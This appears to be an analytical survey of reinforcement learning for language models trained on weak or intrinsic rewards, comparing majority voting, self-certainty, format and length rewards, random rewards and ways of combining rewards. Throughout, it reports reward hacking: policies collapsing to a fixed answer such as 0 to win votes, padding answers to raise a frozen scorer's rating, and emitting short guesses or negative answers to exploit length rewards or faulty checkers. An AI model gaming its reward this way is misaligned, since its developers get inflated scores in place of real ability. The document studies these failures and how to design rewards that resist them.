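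Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that a model rewarded by majority voting can earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question. After their model collapsed, it wrote near-random text followed by a fixed answer that hardly depended on the prompt. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clearer example from step 846 of a run on science questions. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel after deriving the right formula. All the completions agreed, so they earned full reward.

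The 64-sample example suggests how such a habit could start. When answers are scattered, four completions that answer 0 are enough to win the vote, and each gets an advantage of +3.87. If the habit spreads, 0 becomes the most common answer to more questions. Once every completion in a group agrees, they all get the same reward, so the vote can't correct the mistake.

Average accuracy can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which training made 21.6% of problems unsolvable and only 0.7% newly solvable, even though single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

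He and colleagues saw no collapse within 600 steps when training on only 32 or 128 problems, but training on 512 or more did collapse. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour much. Zuo and colleagues' AIME run, which used only 30 problems, fits this pattern. The starting model also matters. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout, while an untuned Qwen model of the same size fell to nearly zero by step 200.

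### Scoring with the current model or a frozen copy

An intrinsic reward can come from the current policy or from an earlier copy, and experiments have given conflicting results about which is safer. Zhao and colleagues tested self-certainty both ways. In the run scored by a frozen earlier copy, the policy learned near step 100 to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Completions became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The run scored by the current policy remained stable, but Gupta and Joshi note that it lasted only 150 steps and that self-certainty from the current policy collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

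Shafayat and colleagues found the opposite for majority voting, where taking the labels from a fixed checkpoint stabilised training. The results are compatible because the frozen models had different tasks. A frozen self-certainty scorer rates the policy's text, so training can push the policy towards text that scores well, whereas a frozen voter produces labels from its own completions, which the policy can't influence. If the designer collects these votes before training, the labels are in effect stored reference answers, some of them wrong. The policy can learn those errors but can't add new ones to the labels.

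*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tried a compromise, using a slowly changing average of past policies as the voter. Each step averages the voter's old weights, which count for between 99% and 99.99% of the result, with the current policy's weights. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 14,000 problems.

| Source of the label | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
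|---|---|---|---|
| Vote by the current policy | 91.7% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Vote by a frozen copy | 88.4% | 51.7% | 15.9% |
| Vote by the slowly updated copy | 94.0% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| Stored answers | 87.2% | 61.8% | 24.6% |

The slowly updated voter performed best of the three and didn't collapse in these runs. On the two harder competition benchmarks, AMC and AIME, it still scored 7 to 8 points lower than training with stored answers. Its labels can improve as the policy improves, but a lasting mistake in the policy would eventually reach the voter.

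### Checking some answers from outside

A small amount of independent information can overrule a wrong consensus, which these adjustments can't do. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when a method selected which problems to label, but not when the problems were chosen at random. In the earlier experiment with a model as its own judge, true answers for 10% of the prompts were enough, so the necessary share depends on the task and the reward.

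The outside information doesn't have to be very accurate to help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives extra weight to votes that a tool-based verifier supports. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the answers this verifier accepted were right, yet the method beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

The 64-sample example shows how this is possible. Suppose the verifier accepts both right answers, one of the four leading wrong answers and four of the scattered ones. Then 2 of the 7 accepted completions (29%) are right. If each accepted completion counts as five votes, the right answer wins with 10 votes, against 8 (5 + 3) for the former leader and at most 5 for any scattered answer. Using the same verifier to discard rejected completions entirely gave worse results than ordinary voting.

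*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses formal proof as the outside check. A program takes the most common answer among a group of completions, translates the problem and that answer into a formal statement, and tries to prove the statement in Lean. If the proof succeeds, completions with that answer earn 1 and the others earn 0. Checking only the most common answer requires one verification per group, however many different answers the group contains.

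If the proof fails, the method penalises the leading answer and favours the others, especially those that appear more than once. Suppose four of eight completions give the leading answer, two share another answer, and the remaining two each give an answer that appears only once. With the penalty strength set to 1, each completion with the leading answer gets a reward of −0.25, each with the shared alternative gets +0.33, and each with a unique answer gets +0.17. The rewards add up to zero but differ between completions, so GRPO can still learn from them.

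For one of the three models tested, this method averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, against 35.56 for training on stored answers. Gupta and Joshi report similarly close results for the other two. Only 84.5% of the answers the check accepted were right. Lean verifies the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. A proof attempt can also fail when the leading answer is right, and the fallback then penalises that answer.

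## Whether format and length can replace correct answers in mathematics

Unlike a majority vote or a formal proof, the combined format and length reward from Xin and colleagues does not depend on the value of the answer. A solution that ends in a boxed 7 gets the same reward as an equally long one that ends in a boxed 8. Models trained with this reward still became about as good at mathematics problems as models rewarded for correct answers. Researchers have looked for explanations of this improvement in the models, the training algorithm and the tests.

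### The argument for leaving out the answers

The case that Xin and colleagues make has four premises:

1. The model can already solve many problems that it gets wrong on a single attempt.
2. A solution needs a readable final answer to count as correct, although a readable answer may still be wrong.
3. Length is related to quality, because very short solutions leave out steps and very long ones repeat themselves or run out of tokens.
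4. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use abilities it already has.

If these premises hold, rewarding readable solutions of moderate length makes the model write more of the correct solutions it could already produce. Xin and colleagues compare the untrained model to a well-prepared student with inefficient habits, and conclude that this kind of training can work without reference answers.

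The first premise limits the claim to models that are already good at the task. The team acknowledges this and expects only small gains from weaker models. The third premise is the weakest, because a wrong solution can easily have a moderate length.

### The experiment

The team trained six models that had already had extra mathematical training. Three were Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The others were DeepSeek-Math, Mathstral (a mathematical version of Mistral) and OctoThinker, which other researchers had made by training Llama 3.1 8B further. The main training set was DeepScaleR, which has about 17,000 competition problems. In separate runs, the team also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 7,500 training problems in the MATH data set.

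The team used GRPO with eight completions per problem and rewarded either correct answers, format alone, or format and length together. The format was valid if SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, could parse the boxed expression. The combined reward used the length curve described earlier, which peaks at half of the 3,072-token limit, and was at most 0 for completions without a valid boxed expression.

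Here are the rewards for four possible completions of one problem:

| Completion | Combined reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, boxed, 400 tokens | 1.45 | +0.71 |
| Wrong, boxed, 1,536 tokens | 2 | +1.17 |
| Right, no box, 1,536 tokens | 0 | −0.52 |
| Cut off at 3,072 tokens, no box | −1 | −1.36 |

The wrong answer gets the largest advantage. By the covariance rule, training on this reward can therefore improve accuracy only if boxed solutions of moderate length are right more often than the model's other completions.

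### Results for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model

The team tested each model on three benchmarks with deterministic decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. These are the results after training on DeepScaleR:

| Reward | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.7% | 50.8% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Correct answers | 26.7% | 74.6% | 57.8% | 53.0% |
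| Format only | 26.7% | 72.6% | 55.4% | 51.6% |
| Format and length | 33.3% | 76.8% | 60.2% | 56.8% |

In the first 15 steps, the run rewarded only for format kept pace with the run rewarded for correct answers and made about 85% of its total gain. After that, the format-only run hardly improved.

The model trained with the combined reward scored 3.8 points higher on average than the model trained with correct answers, a difference of 15 problems out of 613. It solved two more problems on AIME, 11 more on MATH-500 and two more on AMC. The average weights each benchmark equally, so the two AIME problems account for more than half of the lead.

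AIME matters even more in the runs on the MATH data set. The model trained with the combined reward scored 40.0% on AIME and averaged 55.7% overall, against an average of 52.1% for the model trained on correct answers. The whole lead came from four AIME problems. The two models tied on MATH-500, and the one trained on correct answers solved two more AMC problems. These differences are too small to show that rewarding format and length works better than rewarding correct answers, but the two rewards gave similar results on this model.

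### Results for the other models

For each of the six models, Xin and colleagues divide the final score after training on the combined reward by the final score after training on correct answers. The ratios range from 92% to 107%, but they partly reflect what the models could do before training. The 72-billion-weight model scored 56.2% before training, which is already 87% of the 64.5% it reached after training on correct answers.

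It is more informative to compare gains. The last two columns below show how much of the gain from correct answers each reward achieved.

| Model | Before | Correct answers | Format only | Format and length | Share of gain, format only | Share of gain, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 87% | 103% |
| Qwen 7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 91% | 123% |
| Qwen 72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 77% | 78% |
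| Llama-based | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 59% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 101% | 105% |
| Mistral-based | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 44% | 88% |

The format reward alone helped the Llama-based and Mistral-based models much less than it helped Qwen. Results for these two models are the best evidence that the length reward helps. Adding it raised MATH-500 accuracy from 59.0% to 64.6% (28 more problems) for the Llama-based model and from 52.0% to 62.8% (54 more problems) for the Mistral-based one. With both rewards, the two models matched or slightly exceeded the MATH-500 scores they reached when trained on correct answers. Their average scores across benchmarks were still lower than with correct answers, mostly because each model solved two fewer AIME problems.

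DeepSeek-Math scored 1% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, which is very low for a model specialised in mathematics. All three rewards raised its score above 22%, which suggests that the initial score mainly reflected whether the model could give an answer in the expected form.

The team also tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outside mathematics, on science questions and three programming benchmarks. The model averaged 47.5% after training with the combined format and length reward, compared with 37.8% after training on correct answers. Almost all of that difference comes from CruxEval, where a model predicts a program's output. The model trained on format and length scored 57.6% there, while the one trained on correct answers scored 20.9%, below the untrained model's 27.5%. On the other three tests, the two trained models' averages differed by less than one percentage point.

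### Repaired formats and low starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that many surprising results of this kind measure improvement from a starting score that is too low. They examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning, including some that used random rewards or the model's own confidence as the reward. Most reported a score for the untrained model well below the one in its official release or in a standardised evaluation. Some trained models did worse than the untrained model when tested properly. Suitable prompts, sampling temperatures and token limits, or a few worked examples in the prompt, could have produced similar gains without training.

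Xin and colleagues also found that such settings can change scores considerably. The untrained 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 50.8% on MATH-500 with deterministic decoding and 61.7% when they sampled its tokens at a temperature of 0.6, which allows some randomness.

| Training | Valid format | Right answers | Right answers as a share of valid ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% | 71% |
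| Format reward | 96.3% | 70.1% | 73% |
| Imitation of its own well-formatted completions | 95.0% | 71.3% | 75% |
| Correct answers | 95.0% | 74.0% | 78% |

The higher starting score reduces the format reward's gain from about 22 points to 8.4. On this benchmark, the format reward achieved at least 92% of the gain from correct answers with deterministic decoding and 68% with sampling.

The last column assumes that a completion in an invalid format never counts as right. If training had only made more answers readable, and 71% of readable answers had still been right, the format reward would have raised accuracy by 6.4 points, about three quarters of its actual gain. The same calculation accounts for less than half of the gain from training on correct answers. By this estimate, the format reward mostly made more answers readable, while training on correct answers also made the readable ones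 noticeably more accurate.

The third row supports this interpretation. Repeatedly training the model on its own completions that had a valid format worked about as well as the format reward. Training it on stored worked solutions lowered its accuracy to 51.3%, so selecting from the model's own solutions was apparently more useful than showing it someone else's.

The token limit can have an even larger effect. Xin and colleagues list published MATH-500 scores for a 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model scored 60.1% with a limit of 3,000 tokens and 88.1% with 8,000. A reward that shortens such a model's solutions could therefore raise its score under a tight limit without making the model better at mathematics.

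A low starting score makes every reward look better, but it doesn't explain why some rewards help the same model more than others, or why the same reward helps one family of models and not another.

### Random rewards and wrong answers

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested whether a reward needs any connection with correctness. They trained ten models on the DeepScaleR problems with GRPO. Besides a reward for correct answers, they tried one for any non-empty box, one for matching a majority vote, and two that seem useless. Of these last two, one gave each completion a 1 or a 0 at random, and the other rewarded only answers that matched a stored wrong answer. The table shows the change in MATH-500 accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4%.

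| Reward | Change after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 points |
| Majority vote | +27.1 points |
| Wrong answers | +24.1 points |
| Random | +21.4 points |
| Non-empty box | +13.8 points |

The model trained with the box reward peaked at 71.4% at step 150, a gain of 22 points. This was close to the 72.6% that Xin and colleagues measured for format alone. The model's figure is low because it later lost part of that gain.

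The reward for wrong answers may work partly as a format reward, because a program can match an answer only if it can find one in the response. Shao and colleagues also suggest that many of the stored wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward could still reinforce mostly sound reasoning.

Neither suggestion applies to random rewards. If most of the rewarded completions are right, most of the penalised ones are too, so on average GRPO gives right answers no advantage.

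Unlike Qwen models, Llama and OLMo models generally stayed the same or got worse when trained with the box reward, the random reward or wrong answers. Only correct answers substantially improved OLMo2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. A reward can therefore seem to work well simply because researchers tested it on Qwen.

### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen result to a behavior the model had before training. In 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then made up the output because it could not run the code. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with the random reward or the box reward, more than 90% of its solutions contained code.

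With the box reward, the model had switched from words to code on 152 of the 500 test problems by step 150. It solved 83 more of these problems than before, about three quarters of its total gain of 110 problems. The shift towards code alone can't explain the whole gain. If every solution had used code and code solutions had still been right 60.9% of the time, accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points instead of 22.

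The team also made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another run, a completion earned the box reward only if it didn't contain the word "python". Qwen2.5-Math-7B then stopped improving, although it could still improve when the team rewarded correct answers under the same restriction.

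Better formatting alone does not easily explain this last result, because a model can put its answer in a box without using Python. But the restriction also discouraged the model's best method, which could have cancelled out a gain from better formatting.

By contrast, an OLMo model trained to follow instructions used code in 98% of its solutions, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its solutions in words. The box reward alone made this model worse, but combining it with the ban on Python produced a gain of 8.9 points.

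Writing code is probably not the only such habit. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math for avoiding obvious repetition also improved its accuracy. The model's accuracy also depended on its prompt. When the team put a paragraph of meaningless Latin text before each problem, the model scored 68.8% before any reinforcement learning, a larger improvement than the box reward had produced by step 300.

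### The dispute over clipping

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO often updates the model several times on the same completions. At each update, it divides a token's current probability by its probability when it was generated. If this ratio exceeds 1.2, further rewards for the token have no effect, but penalties can still lower its probability.

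Clipping affects rare and common tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit has no effect. Without clipping, rewards and penalties would cancel out on average under a random reward. With it, training favours whatever the model already does most, which for Qwen includes writing code.

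When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer improved the model on average, though a few runs did well by chance. They offered clipping as a hypothesis in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, and presented it as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) came to the opposite conclusion. In the researchers' runs with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They found that clipping made the model's choices more predictable, but this didn't reliably make its answers more accurate.

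Both teams compared small numbers of runs. Under a random reward, the result of each run depends partly on chance, which could explain why similar experiments had different results. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Oertell and others in which random rewards didn't consistently help, and the apparent gains came from the training procedure and how the models were tested.

The dispute over clipping matters less for format and length rewards. Xin and colleagues updated the model only once per batch, so in theory clipping should have no effect, and then repeated the run with clipping removed from the code. Without clipping, the average was 55.0% instead of 56.8%, a difference equivalent to about two AIME problems, and still far above the untrained model's 36.6%. The model can therefore improve with this reward without clipping. This doesn't show what happens with random rewards, because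 format and length give the model a consistent signal that doesn't cancel out.

### Memorised benchmarks

Qwen may have seen some of the test problems in its original training data. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen reconstructed the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its beginning alone in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. If so, training with an uninformative reward could raise Qwen's score by making it more likely to recall memorised answers.

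Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for such recall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. As the model trained on wrong answers, it became better at predicting the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo became worse at predicting both.

The team traced the recall mainly to layers 18 to 20 of the network. It then built a detector for signs of recall and weakened 50 of the network's units whenever the detector found them. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model solved only after training, and weakening the units made the model fail 19 of those 79. The detector flagged none of the 130 problems from two newer benchmarks, AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, so the scores there stayed the same.

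These 19 problems are good evidence that the model sometimes recalls an answer, but the other 109 gains remained after the intervention. Some of those could depend on memory that the intervention didn't disrupt. The analysis also treats problems that changed from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of its conclusion. On LiveMathBench, mostly the same problems improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this small gain to better formatting and existing ability.

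Newer problems are a more direct check on memorisation. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the box reward raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.3 points. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training data, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Xin and colleagues also tested their models on AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and a third benchmark, MinervaMath. They consider all three uncontaminated and report an average of 18.8% for format and length, against 16.3% for correct answers. Yan and colleagues, however, treat MinervaMath as contaminated. Without it, 130 problems remain:

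| Training | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 30 | 5 of 100 | 6 |
| Correct answers | 5 of 30 | 15 of 100 | 20 |
| Format only | 5 of 30 | 11 of 100 | 16 |
| Format and length | 7 of 30 | 10 of 100 | 17 |

All three rewards still improve the model, so memorised test problems can't explain the whole gain. But rewarding format and length no longer beats rewarding correct answers, and adding the length reward to the format reward helps the model solve only one more problem.

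### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already accurate on the training problems. When they used random rewards to train a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. That run used no clipping and broke down around step 150, but a run with clipping also improved accuracy. A weaker Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights didn't improve in the same way, although it may have seen the test problems too, so having seen the problems is not enough for random rewards to work.

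Their mathematical explanation is less convincing. If c of G completions are right, the advantage that random rewards fail to give the right answers is, before division by the standard deviation,

c (G − c) / G

on average. With 16 completions, this is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, so a strong model loses less. But it is also 1.75 if only two are right. The formula also measures only the useful signal that is missing. Right answers still get an average advantage of zero, and a smaller loss is not a source of improvement.

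Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated a model's accuracy from its ability to benefit from training. They took two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its general training on web text and one from shortly after it began a further stage with more selective data. Both versions then trained on the same completions with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points with one set of completions and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9. The quality of the completions can't explain these differences, since it was the same for both versions.

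The arithmetic questions were newly generated, so the model couldn't have memorised them. The team repeated the training with versions of the model from many stages and used the response to random rewards to test for abilities the model already had but wasn't using. The table shows average gains at three stages.

| Stage of the starting model | Correct answers | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in general training | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
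| End of general training | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Shortly after the further stage began | – | +26.8 points |

Random rewards were unreliable even at the last stage shown. Four of the eight runs produced most of the gain and ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 versions from the further stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 and exceeded 10 points for only three. Anyone training a model this way would need correct answers to find out which runs had worked.

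The instructions in the prompt also affected accuracy. Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In one run, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction specified both the task and the answer format, so the model may have learned to reason more reliably, to present its answers properly, or both. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could be as superficial as a better way of choosing words.

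### Whether training adds new ability

Xin and colleagues tested their first and fourth premises by giving the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 64 attempts at each problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was right.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 30 | 470 of 500 | 77 of 83 |
| Correct answers | 22 of 30 | 472 of 500 | 75 of 83 |
| Format only | 20 of 30 | 470 of 500 | 76 of 83 |
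| Format and length | 20 of 30 | 472 of 500 | 77 of 83 |

The untrained model could already solve nearly every MATH-500 and AMC problem at least once, which supports the first premise. Training made the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but hardly changed how many problems it could solve in 64 attempts.

The evidence for the fourth premise is weaker. Two of the benchmarks left almost no room for improvement. On AIME, the only one with more room, the model solved three more problems after training on correct answers and one more after training with each of the other two rewards. These gains are too small to show whether correct answers teach the model something new.

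The starting model may also explain why Xin and colleagues succeeded with OctoThinker, a Llama-based model, when Shao and colleagues mostly failed with Llama. OctoThinker had gone through a further stage of training, and in the OLMo experiments the large gains from random rewards appeared only after such a stage began. The rewards also differed, since Xin and colleagues scored length as well as format.

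The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new rewards on several model families and comparing them with a random reward. Xin and colleagues tested several families but did not train any model with random rewards. Doing so with OctoThinker would show how much of its 17-point gain depended on format and length.

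## Combining rewards and testing an environment before training

GRPO needs one number per completion, so an environment that scores format, length and quality has to combine the scores. There are four common ways to do this:

- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.
- A product multiplies the scores together.
- A gate gives 0 unless a chosen condition holds, and otherwise lets the other scores count.
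- A cap sets a maximum for one score or for the total.

The Verifiers library combines rewards in a weighted sum. One example in Prime Intellect's older documentation gives a keyword score a weight of 1 and a length score a weight of 0.1. The length score is 1 for replies under 500 characters and 0.5 for longer ones, so length changes the total by 0.05.

In a sum, a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another, whereas in a product a single zero makes the total zero. To make one factor of a product less important, the designer has to raise it to a power. Multiplying it by 0.1 doesn't change its importance, because every total shrinks by the same proportion and GRPO divides that proportion out.

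*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) caps the length score based on the main score. If a program passes fewer than half of its tests, its length score can't exceed the share it passes. A short program that passes 30% of its tests therefore gets at most 0.3 for length.

### Why a small weight may not stay small

Suppose four completions all pass the main check and earn 1. A length score between 0 and 1, with a weight of 0.1, adds 0.10, 0.08, 0.02 and 0 to their rewards. The rewards average 1.05 and their standard deviation is 0.041, so GRPO gives advantages of +1.21, +0.73, −0.73 and −1.21. These are as large as the advantages for being right or wrong. Reducing the weight to 0.01 would not change the advantages, because the differences between rewards and the standard deviation would both shrink tenfold.

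The weight works as intended in a mixed group. Suppose two completions are right and two are wrong, and one right and one wrong completion each earn the extra 0.10 for length. The advantages are then +1.09 and +0.90 for the right completions and −0.90 and −1.09 for the wrong ones. The length term determines the advantages only when the main score is the same for the whole group.

When every completion in a group fails, as is common on hard problems, a length term with any positive weight decides the whole update, so a short guess scores higher than a long attempt. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes the same effect in majority voting, where a tiny extra reward produces full-sized advantages in a group whose answers all agree, even if the shared answer is wrong.

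Two changes to the algorithm make the weight matter again. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by the weights and adds them up. It then rescales the whole batch by a common factor, a step the table omits.

| Length term | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
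| 0.10 | +1.21 | +0.05 | +0.12 |
| 0.08 | +0.73 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| 0.02 | −0.73 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| 0 | −1.21 | −0.05 | −0.12 |

Whether omitting the division helps depends on the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without it for a learned reward model, whose scores are noisy and so close together that dividing magnifies the noise. Omitting the division made little difference for sparse rewards without noise.

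In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, a model trained without the division never learned the format. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, 76% of outputs had the right format with ordinary GRPO, 81% with separate normalisation and 0% without the division. The division may have been needed to enlarge the small format differences in groups where correctness was equal.

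Separate normalisation also preserves differences in total reward that GRPO loses. Suppose two completions are each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1, and one completion earns neither. GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. With separate normalisation, its advantage is twice as large if it earns both.

But the method still doesn't account for the size of the differences within one reward. In an example from Leng and colleagues, all eight completions are correct and one has a length score 0.01 below the others. With both weights at 1, that completion gets −2.47. In another group, four completions are correct with full marks for length, and four are wrong with no marks for length. Each wrong completion gets −1.87, so a correct completion that is very slightly too long is penalized more than a wrong one.

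### How gates perform

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining a reward for correct answers with a reward for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did on new mathematics problems. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is right.

| Training reward | Problems solved | Average tokens |
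|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Lower of the two scores | 21.9% | 9 |
| Equal weights, Dr. GRPO | 21.2% | 9 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 21.7% | 9 |
| Gate on correctness | 58.1% | 175 |

The gate gave 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a long correct one and 1 for a short correct one. With every other method except rewarding correctness alone, the model ended up writing nine-token guesses. Short correct solutions existed, but short guesses were much easier to produce. When scores are either 0 or 1, taking the lowest score is the same as multiplying them, and a long correct solution gets 0, just like a wrong answer. Nearly all of the untrained model's solutions were too long, so multiplying the scores rewarded hardly any of its correct solutions.

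The team also tested a reward for negative answers, which imitates a faulty checker. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 protected the 4-billion-parameter model, which still solved 61.6% of the problems. But a 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time and solved 4.0%. Lowering the weight of this reward only delayed the smaller model's collapse.

Liu and colleagues had similar trouble with weights when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to stay under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. A gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers had a clearer effect. With separate normalisation, the gate raised accuracy on the AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model had scored 55.4% and exceeded the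 limit 85.6% of the time.

A gate can't help when every completion passes it, because any differences in reward then come only from the remaining scores. Leng and colleagues trained one model on several tasks with gated length rewards, plus a gated reward-model score for writing. Dropping these extra rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3. Their method, *CONCUR*, keeps the extra rewards but gives equal extra scores to all completions with the highest possible main score. It also stops an extra reward from reversing the order set by the main one. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) has the same aim. On average across three models, *CONCUR* did better than seven existing methods and than dropping the extra rewards.

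### Auditing the email task

Most of these experiments used stored answers or tests for the gate. The email task has neither, so its designer has to choose a gate that a program or a judge can check. The designer can see what each choice would reinforce by scoring a few deliberately bad completions by hand.

Suppose the supplier's email is 180 words long, all five completions are valid JSON, and the program counts only the words in the summary field. The quality marks are invented, but they are typical of a judge that gives fluent prose high marks. In the weighted sum, format and length each have a weight of 0.2 and quality has a weight of 0.6. For the gate, a judge answers a separate yes-or-no question: does the summary give the new delivery day and the supplier's request, and does every claim in it come from the email? If the answer is no, the reward is 0. Otherwise it is the weighted sum.

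| Completion | Format | Length | Quality | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good summary | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Empty summary field | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Email copied out | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Fluent invention | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 100 words of filler | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0 |

If these five formed one group, GRPO would give them the following advantages:

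| Completion | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good summary | +1.14 | +1.34 | +1.54 |
| Empty summary field | −1.57 | −1.02 | −0.80 |
| Email copied out | +0.12 | −0.65 | +0.85 |
| Fluent invention | +0.92 | +1.08 | −0.80 |
| 100 words of filler | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.80 |

Adding the rewards reinforces the invented summary almost as strongly as the good one. It also gives filler more than twice the reward of an empty field, so a weak model that produces only those two would learn to write filler. Multiplying the rewards discourages copying, because the copied email is too long, but it still rewards the invented summary.

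The gate removes the reward for invention and makes copying more attractive than before. The copied email's reward is still 0.66, but three of the other completions now earn 0, which lowers the group's average. The designer therefore needs another condition, such as rejecting any summary that repeats more than 12 words in a row from the email:

```python
def combined(valid_json, accurate, copied, length, quality):
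    if not valid_json or not accurate or copied:
        return 0.0
    return 0.2 + 0.2 * length + 0.6 * quality
```

Now only the good summary earns a reward. Its advantage is +2 and the others get −0.5.

This gate depends on the judge assessing accuracy correctly. If the judge misses the invented content, the completion's reward returns to 0.88. A strict gate can also leave a weak model with little to learn from, because few groups contain a completion that passes.

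A cap, such as limiting the total to 0.3 unless the summary is accurate, would give such a model more feedback. But in a group that contains only the empty field, the invention and the filler, the rewards would be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The invention and the filler would each get +0.71, so the model would again learn to fill the field.

### Tests before training

An audit like this takes minutes and should come before any training. Other useful test cases are an empty reply, the prompt repeated back and a lone punctuation mark. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. The test should also include good completions in unusual layouts. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correctly rewritten answers.

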